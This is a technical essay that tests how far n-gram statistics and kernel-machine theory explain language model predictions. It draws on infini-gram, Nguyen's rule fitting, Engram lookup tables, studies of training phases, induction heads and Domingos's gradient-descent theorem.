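Nearly all the two-token runs that a language model writes occur somewhere in its training data. If the model works by n-gram statistics, counts of such runs should also predict which token it writes next. An n-gram model makes this prediction with a single formula. Write c for the last n−1 tokens and w for a candidate next token:

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

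A small corpus might contain five sentences: "The old dog slept. The young dog slept. The old cat purred. A tired dog barked. The dog ate." With n = 4, the model predicts the word after "the tired dog" from all three words. They never occur together in this corpus, so the formula gives 0/0. This is the sparsity problem. With a larger corpus, the problem returns at longer contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Backoff drops the earliest word and tries again. "Tired dog" occurs once, before "barked", so "barked" gets a probability of 1.

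"Slept" then gets 0, although it would be a good continuation. Zeros are a serious problem for perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, because perplexity becomes infinite if the model gives a probability of 0 to even one token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

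The usual form of backoff avoids this by shortening the context separately for each candidate until it finds a count. "Slept" follows two of the four occurrences of "dog", so it gets 1/2, and "ate" gets 1/4. But "barked" keeps its probability of 1, so the probabilities add up to at least 1.75, and the modeller has to scale them down.

### The longest match

For a long time, n-gram models stopped at about n = 5 because the tables of counts became too big. A table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on n by storing the text itself with a suffix array and counting n-grams only when a query requires it.

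A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. For the string "aabaca", with positions numbered from 0, the sorted endings are a (5), aabaca (0), abaca (1), aca (3), baca (2) and ca (4), so the array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Endings that start the same way are next to each other. To count how often "a" occurs, a program finds the first and last endings that start with "a". These are the first and fourth entries, so the count is four. The program finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion entries. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. On the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, counting a sequence of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

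Infini-gram finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and estimates the next token's probabilities from the counts of what followed it. It shortens the context only when the context itself is missing from the corpus, so all candidate tokens share one context and their probabilities add up to one, though many of those probabilities are still zero.

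Liu and colleagues used a corpus of 360 billion tokens, from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if infini-gram assigned a probability above 50% to the token the human writer had used. It was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the sequence it used was at least 16 tokens long (15 matching tokens plus the one to predict), it was correct more than 75% of the time. The median length was 7. Infini-gram was good at finishing words such as "hippopotamus" and names such as "Trinity College". It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often depends on knowing a fact.

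These figures show how often the n-gram counts agree with human writing. Infini-gram agreed about as often with text that Liu and colleagues generated using neural models, so a fairly high rate of agreement with n-gram counts does not distinguish a language model from a person.

### What counts add to a network

Liu and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of prediction:

P(w) = λ P_infini-gram(w) + (1 − λ) P_network(w)

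Mixing infini-gram's predictions with a network's, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 for infini-gram, reduced perplexity for every network tested, by up to 73%. λ took a different value when the corpus contained only one continuation. If a network were already computing the same counts, the mixture would predict no better than the network alone.

That figure is the proportion by which the mixture narrowed the gap between the network's perplexity and a perfect score of 1. The network was a version of SILO with 1.3 billion parameters, and its perplexity on a collection of emails from the company Enron fell from 15.71 to 4.85. SILO's developers had trained it only on permissively licensed text, whereas the infini-gram corpus came from the Pile, which includes Enron emails. Much of the gain probably came from this extra data.

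GPT-J is a fairer comparison because its training data was the Pile. Its perplexity fell from 6.51 to 5.85, which closes 12% of the gap. The counts therefore preserve some information that the network did not retain from the same text, as expected if its weights can store only a small part of the corpus. For Meta's Llama-2 70B, the gap also narrowed by 12%, or by 19% when Liu and colleagues added another 1.4 trillion tokens to the index.

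The mixture had better perplexity than the network alone, but in preliminary experiments it sometimes did worse at open-ended writing, because infini-gram occasionally predicted a completely irrelevant token and the text then went off topic.

### Keep, drop or replace

Nguyen compared n-gram statistics directly with a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. His rules are more flexible than backoff, which can only remove tokens from the start of the context. A rule can keep a token, drop it as if it had never been there, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. Applied to "the tired dog" in the five-sentence corpus, three of these rules give three different answers:

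| Treatment of "the", "tired", "dog" | Sequence to look for | What follows it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, keep, keep | tired dog | barked | barked |
| Keep, wildcard, keep | the (any word) dog | slept, slept | slept |
| Keep, drop, keep | the dog | ate | ate |

Under the wildcard rule, the sequence matches "the old dog" and "the young dog". "Slept" follows both, so its probability is 2/2 = 1. The exact adjective often makes no difference to what comes next, so the rule combines evidence from different adjectives.

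One of Nguyen's examples comes from a story about a rhinoceros called Roxy. After "Roxy loved to", the transformer's top prediction was "play", but the next word in the story was "climb". The best-matching rule, which applies after a full stop, any token, and then "loved to", also predicted "play". So a rule can match a model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and tested it on 100 stories kept out of training, about 22,000 tokens. At each position he selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, measuring distance as half the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. The table shows top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the selected rule and the model had the same most likely next token.

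| Rules allowed | Number of rules at 7 tokens | Up to 1 token of context | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 610 | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Keep or drop | 128 | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Suffix (best number of final tokens) | 8 | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Plain backoff (longest match) | 1 | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules that reach back up to seven tokens, which looks like a mistake. His totals for one to six tokens are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233. Another 377 rules reach back exactly seven tokens, which brings the total to 610.

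The headline figures of 79% and 68% instead come from selecting rules by the largest difference on any single token. The 79% is for the same model on TinyStories. The 68% is for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested on about 20,000 tokens from other articles. On TinyStories, the model's top prediction was correct for only 69.6% of tokens, which is lower than the 79% rate at which the rules matched the model.

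### Selecting the rule afterwards

Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the model's prediction, so the 78% measures how well the rules describe predictions and doesn't measure how well they forecast them. In the toy example, a transformer could have predicted "barked", "slept" or "ate", and one of the three rules would have matched it.

Nguyen was aware that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would achieve perfect top-1 agreement and explain nothing. To rule this out, he also reported how close the selected rules came to the model's full set of probabilities. The average distance between model and rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. That counts against the trivial explanation, but some of the fall may also come from picking the closest rule in hindsight, because adding rules can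 never make the closest one further away. A distance of 0.27 still means moving about a quarter of the probability between tokens to turn one prediction into the other.

The bottom two rows of the table show how much it can matter to select a rule after seeing the model's prediction. Both use only the last few tokens, with none dropped from the middle. The suffix rules use whichever number of tokens best fits the model's prediction, whereas plain backoff always uses the longest match. This difference alone raises agreement from 56.7% to 65.6%. Plain backoff is the only entry that predicts the model's next token without first looking at it. On Wikipedia its agreement was 43.9%, and it did no better with seven tokens of context than with four.

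Turning the other rules into forecasts would require a method that selects a rule from the context without access to the model's prediction. Nguyen leaves this to future work. If selecting well required another large network, that network would account for most of the match with the model's predictions, and the counts would explain very little.

He trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data. When the five made similar predictions in a context, some n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data. Agreement among the models therefore helps predict when a rule will match, though not which one.

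The rules' fit changes during training but hardly changes with model size, at least over the range Nguyen tested. After one pass through TinyStories, agreement was 77.9% for a model with 160 million parameters and 78.2% for one with 1.4 billion, even though the larger model predicted the stories more accurately (66.9% against 63.2%). But current leading models are hundreds of times larger, and their developers train them on much more varied text and then on tasks with right and wrong answers.

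Nguyen does not claim that the result extends to state-of-the-art models. He considers it "intuitively clear" that they go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He suggests that similar rules might still work if they used categories of words instead of individual tokens. This is possible, but the categories would have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a category such as "words that complete this proof correctly" would make the rules accurate by putting the reasoning into the category.

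### From tokens to answers

With 78% agreement on single tokens, the rules would match the model on all 20 tokens of a sentence only 0.7% of the time if disagreements fell at random (0.78^20 ≈ 0.007). They probably don't fall at random, because some stretches of text are much more predictable than others. More importantly, some tokens matter much more to the answer than others.

In Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, one line of a plan might read "pick up block A and stack it on block C". If each word is a token, the line has ten tokens. An n-gram model could easily learn eight of them from a long list of such lines, because they are the same every time. The other two, "A" and "C", determine whether the plan works. A predictor that always got the eight right and the two wrong would solve no problems, but it would still agree with a model that solved every problem on 80% of tokens.

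Two predictors can also disagree on the token but not on the content, as when one predicts "big" and the other "large". Even close copies of the same model disagree fairly often. Developers commonly shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running that model, reports 88.2% top-1 agreement between the original and a heavily compressed version. Unsloth distributes the compressed version, and its figure isn't directly comparable with Nguyen's because the models and texts differ. Still, it suggests that Nguyen's 78% shouldn't be judged against 100%.

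Nguyen's method also favors the rules by giving both the rule and the model the correct text of the story so far at every position. A rule that had to write the story itself would soon be continuing its own mistakes, as seems to have happened when Liu and colleagues used infini-gram to help write text. A better test of the n-gram account would score complete answers generated by the rules, or measure agreement only on tokens where a different choice makes the answer wrong.

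### N-gram tables inside new models

Engineers have since built n-gram lookup into language models, which gives another way to test how much of a model's computation lookup can replace. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a transformer uses several layers just to recognise a familiar name. In an example they take from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" at first represents the last word as a country. It represents a royal title by the fourth layer and Diana herself only in the sixth. Their module, Engram, lets the model look up such phrases in a table.

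At each position, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. A table with a separate row for every possible key would be far too large, since a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows about ten billion pairs and a quadrillion triples. Engram instead converts each key into a row number with a fixed calculation called hashing. Unrelated keys sometimes land on the same row, so Engram hashes each key in eight ways and joins the rows it finds. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) illustrates the same technique in a model from Alibaba. At the last word of "New York City", the model looks up "York City" and "New York City", reads eight rows of 128 numbers for each, and gets a vector of 2,048 numbers.

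The rows hold vectors that the model learns during training, not counts of next tokens. Engram also has a gate that compares the retrieved vector with what the network has computed from the rest of the context, then multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1, so it can suppress an entry that doesn't fit. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate's value was highest at the ends of names and stock phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Unlike an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from its table alone, Engram uses its table as one input to a much larger computation.

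Cheng and colleagues tested how large the table should be. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks called experts and activate only a few of them for each token. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the inactive parameters from experts to the table. The models predicted text best with about 20–25% of those parameters in the table, and got worse when the share rose much above that. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". Even at the best setting, the average prediction error fell only slightly, from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

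They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens, one with a table and one without.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3% | 30.7% |
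| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9% | 55.9% |

The lookup table improved the reasoning tasks most and the two tests of recall least, although one might expect it to help most with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that with the table, the early layers don't need to reassemble familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. As evidence, they report that the fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one. Because they compared only one model of each kind, some of the smaller differences may be noise.

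When the researchers switched the table off in the finished model, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a reading test in which the prompt contains the passage. The model had evidently come to rely on the table for facts, though it could have stored them without one, since a model trained without a table scored nearly as well on TriviaQA. They did not report how reasoning scores changed, because switching off a component the network trained with can disrupt complex tasks for other reasons.

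Developers now use such tables in much larger models. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026)* lists Engram as part of the architecture. Unsloth puts Engram at 196 billion parameters, with keys of up to four tokens, and the rest of the network at 552 billion. Clubic's *Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba's model of that name, launched in November 2026, has a table of 328 billion parameters alongside a network of 2.4 trillion.

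Cheng and colleagues found that moving a language model's spare parameters into a table of two- and three-token sequences helped at first, but did harm beyond about a quarter of them. This is evidence against the simplest n-gram account, in which a model succeeds mostly by matching short runs of tokens, because a larger table should then have kept helping or at least done no harm. It is much weaker evidence about retrieval in general. A common hypothesis holds that the ordinary layers of a transformer also work partly as a memory, with patterns in the network's internal state as keys. The experts that the table could not replace may therefore also be retrieving things, using keys much more abstract than the last three tokens.

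## How the fit to n-gram statistics changes during training

A network starts training with random weights, and its first predictions match no n-gram rule. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how a match develops and then weakens. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, designs that carry a running memory forward instead of looking back at each earlier token.

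The test material was about 117,000 sentences from the web that occur in none of the models' training data. The researchers cut each sentence off at a randomly chosen word and recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to that word. They then tried to predict this probability from three quantities:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity

Frequency is how common the word is in the training corpus. The 5-gram probability comes from counts of what followed the previous four words, with backoff. Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it, measured with a separate set of word vectors.

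For each checkpoint, they fitted the constant a and the three coefficients to two thirds of the sentences. The resulting formula did almost equally well on the remaining third. This test is stricter than Nguyen's because it uses the same formula for every word, whereas Nguyen picked the best rule at each position after seeing the model's prediction.

### What the 98% measures

Michaelov and colleagues report that the three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. The figure is an R², which compares the formula's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

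R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the formula) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 1 means the formula predicts every log-probability exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

The fit was best early in training, when the coefficient for frequency was highest. R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. A model at that stage has learned which words are common and little else, so a formula that includes word frequency fits it well.

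Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of 124 million parameters each. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequency at around step 1,000, when they could not yet write coherent text. At that step, one model continued "This is" with "a few of the first of the same of the world's", and 86.5% of all completions contained the phrase "of the first".

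After the peak, R² fell sharply and then levelled off. It never dropped below 0.5 in any model after the first 128 training steps. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, during the phase when they began to beat smaller models on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the large models had started to use more complex cues. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, but both changes come with more training, so it doesn't show that one caused the other.

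Much of the variance behind an R² of 0.5 comes from differences that any good predictor of English would reproduce, so the figure does not show that simple statistics account for half of what a model does. For example, "the" is far more common than "rhinoceros", and a perfect predictor would usually give it a higher probability too. Michaelov and colleagues give no R² for a perfect predictor or for people guessing the next word, so it is unclear how much of the 0.5 is specific to language models. The fit also hardly changed when they took the counts from a corpus the model had not trained on, which suggests that the formula captures general facts about English more than a model's memory of its own training text.

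An R² of 0.5 also allows large errors. Suppose the log-probabilities, measured in bits, have a standard deviation of 5. The formula's typical error is 5 × √0.5, or about 3.5 bits, which is a factor of roughly 12 in probability. With an R² of 0.98, it would be a factor of 1.6. A model that gives 85 a probability of 0.9 after "37 + 48 =" differs from one that gives it 0.1 by a factor of only 9, so the formula could miss the whole difference between a model that can add and one that can't. Tokens that decide an answer are also rare in ordinary text, so they barely affect R². The test sentences were mostly ordinary prose, shown without surrounding text, so the models had little to use except local wording.

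### From common words to longer sequences

The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. At first, the frequency coefficient rose steeply from about zero and the similarity coefficient rose with it, while the 5-gram coefficient stayed at zero or dipped slightly below. Then the frequency coefficient fell as the 5-gram coefficient rose. Finally, all three stabilized. Correlations with individual n-gram models also peaked in order of length, from single words up to 5-grams. Mamba and RWKV showed the same pattern, though Michaelov and colleagues trained those models on only about 2 billion tokens.

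Larger models went further in this direction, ending with more weight on 5-grams and less on word frequency. But even fully trained models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram counts implied.

Chang and colleagues had found the same order of peaks, and they also compared their five models with one another. The models' predictions were most alike when they matched word frequency, drifted apart until they were close to 5-gram predictions, and then became steadily more alike until training ended. The models could have been converging partly on longer n-grams, but exact matches become rare in new text as the sequences get longer.

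Nguyen's training curves for children's stories show a similar progression. The model's predictions approached rules that use up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them. When training ended, the predictions were still getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens.

Nguyen also trained a larger model for ten passes through the stories, until it overfitted, meaning it kept improving on its training stories while getting worse on new ones. When the model could see only the last few tokens, it also got worse on the training stories as training continued. He infers that memorising long contexts made the model worse at capturing statistics about short ones. If so, memorising passages and learning n-gram statistics compete for a network's capacity, although critics of language models often treat them as the same thing.

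In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia models text generated by n-gram models. Text from a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it, has realistic pairs of neighbouring tokens but no other structure. A network that used only these pairs could predict the text as well as possible, but one that also relies on grammar and topic should do worse.

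The networks' prediction error on text generated from unigram and bigram statistics reached a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, then fell again. The rise would be expected if the networks had begun to rely on structure that this text lacks. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the error fell again because the networks had learned to infer from the text which statistics it follows. In late checkpoints of the largest model, predictions improved as the text went on, though the researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

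Image networks also learn simple statistics before complex ones. Belrose and colleagues edited pictures from one class so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. About 1,000 steps into training, one image network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the other class, four times the rate expected by chance. Later in training, networks became less sensitive to these statistics. Belrose and colleagues also prove that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of these averages and correlations. Learning common words before longer sequences therefore looks like an example of a general tendency in neural networks, and we can infer little from it about what they can do by the end of training.

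### A bigram model inside the network

Networks keep bigram statistics after their predictions move beyond them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a bigram model inside trained transformers with up to about 1 billion parameters. They froze each network's weights and trained a mask that sets some of them to zero. They trained it to keep few weights and to make the remaining network's predictions match bigram probabilities.

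The match to the bigram model stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of the full model's size, and much smaller sets of weights matched it almost as well. In Pythia 1B, a mask that kept 0.17% of the weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors, gave log-probabilities that correlated at 0.96 with a bigram model's, compared with at most 0.63 for the full network. The feed-forward part of the first layer held more of the selected weights than any other part of the network. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and a bigram prediction needs only the current token.

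Choosing which of several hundred million weights to keep is a kind of training, so the search might build a bigram model that the network never uses. Chang and Bergen found fairly good matches to a bigram model even in networks with random weights, particularly when they supplied token vectors from a trained model. They got better evidence by removing the selected weights from the full network, which made it repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect.

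The full network therefore depends on these weights, but this does not make it a bigram model. Later layers use the first layer's output, so damaging the first layer would ruin their computation whether it was simple or sophisticated. The result is consistent with a network that makes a rough prediction from the current token and revises it in its other layers.

### Counting over the prompt

All the counts so far come from the training corpus. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that does something similar with the prompt. It consists of two attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that look back over earlier tokens and copy information from them.

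Suppose a prompt contains the made-up words "blick dax", then other text, then "blick" again (the pattern A B … A). In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "dax" records that "blick" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "blick" attends to the position with that record and copies "dax" forward, which makes "dax" more likely as the next token. The later head can use the record only after the earlier head has written it, so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers.

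If the induction head divided its attention equally among all the matches, it would give each next token its bigram probability, computed from counts in the prompt instead of the training corpus. It also makes errors typical of a bigram model. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting this "Potter" because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

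Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A long random sequence almost certainly never occurred in the training data, so corpus counts cannot be used to predict how it continues, yet a model with induction heads can continue it when it repeats. The heads store no table of sequences and apply the same rule whatever the tokens are. This rules out the claim that a language model predicts only from the n-gram statistics of its training corpus. Nguyen acknowledges that an analysis based on training data leaves out learning from the prompt.

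A deflationary account is still too weak if it adds the prompt's own bigrams to those of the corpus. Given "12 + 10 = 22" and then "37 + 48 =", a literal induction head would raise the probability of 22, which followed the earlier equals sign, rather than that of the correct answer, 85.

### How much induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads and similar circuits may account for most in-context learning. They measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than the usual sense of learning a task from examples in the prompt. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the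 correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models didn't form induction heads and developed little of the advantage.

The researchers then changed the architecture so that each head could match on a blend of the current token and the previous one, which removes the need for a second layer. With this change, one-layer models also developed the advantage, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage.

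For large models, the evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might at this stage learn a general ability to combine computations from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other ways of using the prompt.

The timing roughly agrees with Belrose and colleagues' results. Pythia models see about 2 million tokens per step, and their error on n-gram text began to fall for the second time after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. However, the largest Pythia model showed in-context learning of bigram text only after step 8,000, or about 16 billion tokens.

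Induction heads may also do more than copy exact repeats. Olsson and colleagues propose that large models have circuits that match by resemblance, so that if something like A came before something like B, then A makes B more likely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens, and report that these heads are responsible for tasks such as translating individual words. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

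Counting exact sequences in the prompt cannot explain such a paraphrase. An n-gram account would have to count sequences with similar meanings, so its predictions would depend on how one measures similarity, as in nearest-neighbour and kernel models of in-context learning.

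## The theorem that gradient descent yields a kernel machine

Anyone who explains a language model's answers by their similarity to its training data has to specify how to measure similarity. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that training itself supplies the measure. A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

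f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Each training example xᵢ contributes its similarity to the query x, multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and b is a constant. Kernel regression, as applied to 37 + 48 at the start, divides by the total similarity, so its output stays within the range of the training answers, while a kernel machine's output can fall outside that range.

### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

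Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's parameters w a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss L, which measures the model's error on its training data. If the steps are infinitely small, the parameters follow a smooth path called a gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L

Let y(x) be the model's output for any query x. As the parameters move, the output moves too, and the chain rule gives its speed:

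dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L

The loss is a sum over the training examples, and each example affects it only through the model's output for that example. So ∇L = Σ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output for example i. Substituting this gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

The dot product at the end is the tangent kernel, written Kₜ(x, xᵢ) because it can change with time. It is large when changing the parameters to raise the output for xᵢ also raises the output for x. So when training corrects an error on one example, the output for every other input changes in proportion to its tangent kernel with that example.

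Adding up these movements over the whole of training gives the final output, where y₀ is the output before training:

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The path kernel P(x, xᵢ) is the tangent kernel summed along the path, ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. Domingos multiplies and divides each term by it:

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ)

This looks like a kernel machine, with y₀ as the constant and each aᵢ as a weighted average of −L′ᵢ over training. The proof applies to any architecture whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. Real training takes finite steps, which is why the title includes "approximately".

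Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and says the same of deep networks. He argues that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that running the network matches the query against all of them at once. He thinks this helps explain why performance can fall quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example. He also doubts the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data. If he is right, a proof would establish much of what the retrieval and interpolation accounts claim, without the need for experiments that test models on disguised planning problems.

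### One training point

The theorem is easy to check by hand on a model with one parameter, y = wx. The model starts at w = 0 and trains on a single example, x = 1 with target y = 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Then L′ = w − 2, so the gradient flow is dw/dt = 2 − w, and w rises towards 2 as w = 2(1 − e^(−t)). If training stops at t = 5, w is 1.987 and the model's output at x = 3 is 5.96.

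The path-kernel form gives the same number. The gradient of wx with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel between the query 3 and the training point 1 is 3 × 1 = 3 throughout training. Over five units of time, this adds up to a path kernel of 15. The average of 2 − w over the same period is 0.397. The output starts at 0, so the prediction is 15 × 0.397 = 5.96.

The training data consists of the single point 1, so the query at 3 is outside its convex hull. If the true rule is doubling, the model is still almost exactly right, and it would be right at 1,000 too. A kernel form therefore does not imply that predictions fail far from the data. If the true rule were y = 2x², the correct answer at 3 would be 18 and the same model would be badly wrong, though the theorem would hold in that case too.

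In this model, similarity as measured by the path kernel can increase with distance. The training point has a path kernel of 5 with itself, 15 with the query 3 and 5,000 with the query 1,000. Domingos notes that the path kernel of a linear model reduces to a dot product, and that inputs can be far apart in ordinary distance but close in gradient space. Both points weaken his explanation of why networks are brittle, which relies on how kernel methods behave when similarity decreases with distance.

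The word "memorizes" does not fit well either. After training, this model is just the number 1.987. Training on x = 2 with the answer 4 would also have brought w close to 2, so nobody could work out the training example from the weight. The example appears in the formula because the derivation records it, but the model does not store it. The measurements of storage capacity also showed that a language model's weights have far too little room for its training text, so a superposition of all the examples must lose almost everything about most of them.

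### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, training sets coefficients that stay the same for every query. Domingos acknowledges in his first remark after the proof that his coefficients and his b depend on the query, but this difference matters more than he suggests.

Suppose that −L′ for one training example is 2 during the first half of training and 0.2 during the second half. The tangent kernel between query A and this example is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, while for query B it is 0 and then 1. Both queries have the same path kernel with the example, so they are equally similar to it by this measure. But the coefficient is 2 for query A and 0.2 for query B, so the example contributes ten times as much to the answer for A as to the answer for B.

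If the coefficients can vary with the query, any function can be written in the form of this equation. For any function f and any kernel K that is never zero, setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and every other coefficient to 0 makes the sum equal f(x). The informative part of Domingos's result is that his coefficients come from the errors the model made during training.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, keep this information by stopping the derivation before the division. Each training example then contributes, at each moment, its error multiplied by the tangent kernel. Stopping there also avoids dividing by the path kernel, which can be zero because the tangent kernel is sometimes negative. They conclude that the network's rate of change at any instant is exactly a kernel machine. The trained network is the accumulated result of these machines, whose kernels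 may differ. They also derive a version for finite steps, with an error term that shrinks with the squares of the step sizes.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error term. Real training changes the weights in discrete steps. For each step, Bell and colleagues calculate the training examples' gradients at the starting weights, because those gradients determined the step, and average the query's gradient along the straight line from the starting weights to the new ones. This gives the exact change in the output. A network trained for 10,000 steps is then a sum of 10,000 kernel machines, and their coefficients no longer depend on the query.

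These machines combine into a single one if the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output stays constant. This happens when the outputs are log-probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The loss on an example is minus the log-probability of the right class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss. With squared error, the derivative changes as the model improves, so the machines don't combine into one. The exact result also requires the network to start with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the weights of its last layer to zero.

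This removes the objection about coefficients, but all the differences in how training examples affect an answer are now in the kernel, since every example has the same coefficient. Computing the kernel requires the network's weights from every step of training. Bell and colleagues computed it for a small network that sorts points into three classes, and reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they had to divide each training step into 200 parts to get an accurate match.

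The kernel they computed does not behave as if the network were matching a query to nearby examples. Its values were not proportional to ordinary distance, and in most directions the kernel-based predictions became more confident further from the training data. They suggest that this confidence, which is often misplaced, may help explain why networks handle unfamiliar inputs badly. Domingos describes a different failure, in which a network goes wrong because no stored example is close enough.

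### A kernel that training shapes

Domingos argues that deep learning, like other kernel methods, relies on predefined features, namely the gradients of a predefined function. Engineers choose the function's architecture in advance, but its gradients depend on the weights, which change as the model trains on data.

Many networks end in a linear layer, so that y = v · h(x), where h(x) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The gradient with respect to v is h(x), so the tangent kernel contains the term h(x) · h(xᵢ), along with terms from the earlier layers. If training changes the representation h, it usually changes the kernel too. If a network learned to add and ended up with nearly the same h for all sums with the same total, this part of the kernel would be like the one described at the start, which does the addition itself. The theorem would still hold for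 that network, so it does not rule out learned representations or algorithms.

Courtois and colleagues looked for such an algorithm in a task where a network receives the outline of a shape and has to fill it in. A simple procedure solves the task by moving along each row of pixels, counting the outline pixels passed so far, and filling in wherever the count is odd. After training on 10,000 shapes, the network scored 99.80% on a measure of overlap between its filled shapes and the correct ones, but only 51% on a much more convoluted shape.

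They reasonably infer that the network had not learned the general procedure. They also take the failure as support for Domingos's reading, but another of their experiments counts against this. They used plain gradient descent to train a small network on rows of 64 positions, each with two marked positions, to decide whether the middle of the row lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 examples, the network was right on all 2,016 possible rows. The theorem covers this network, which generalised perfectly, but not the shape-filling network, which they trained with a more complex optimiser.

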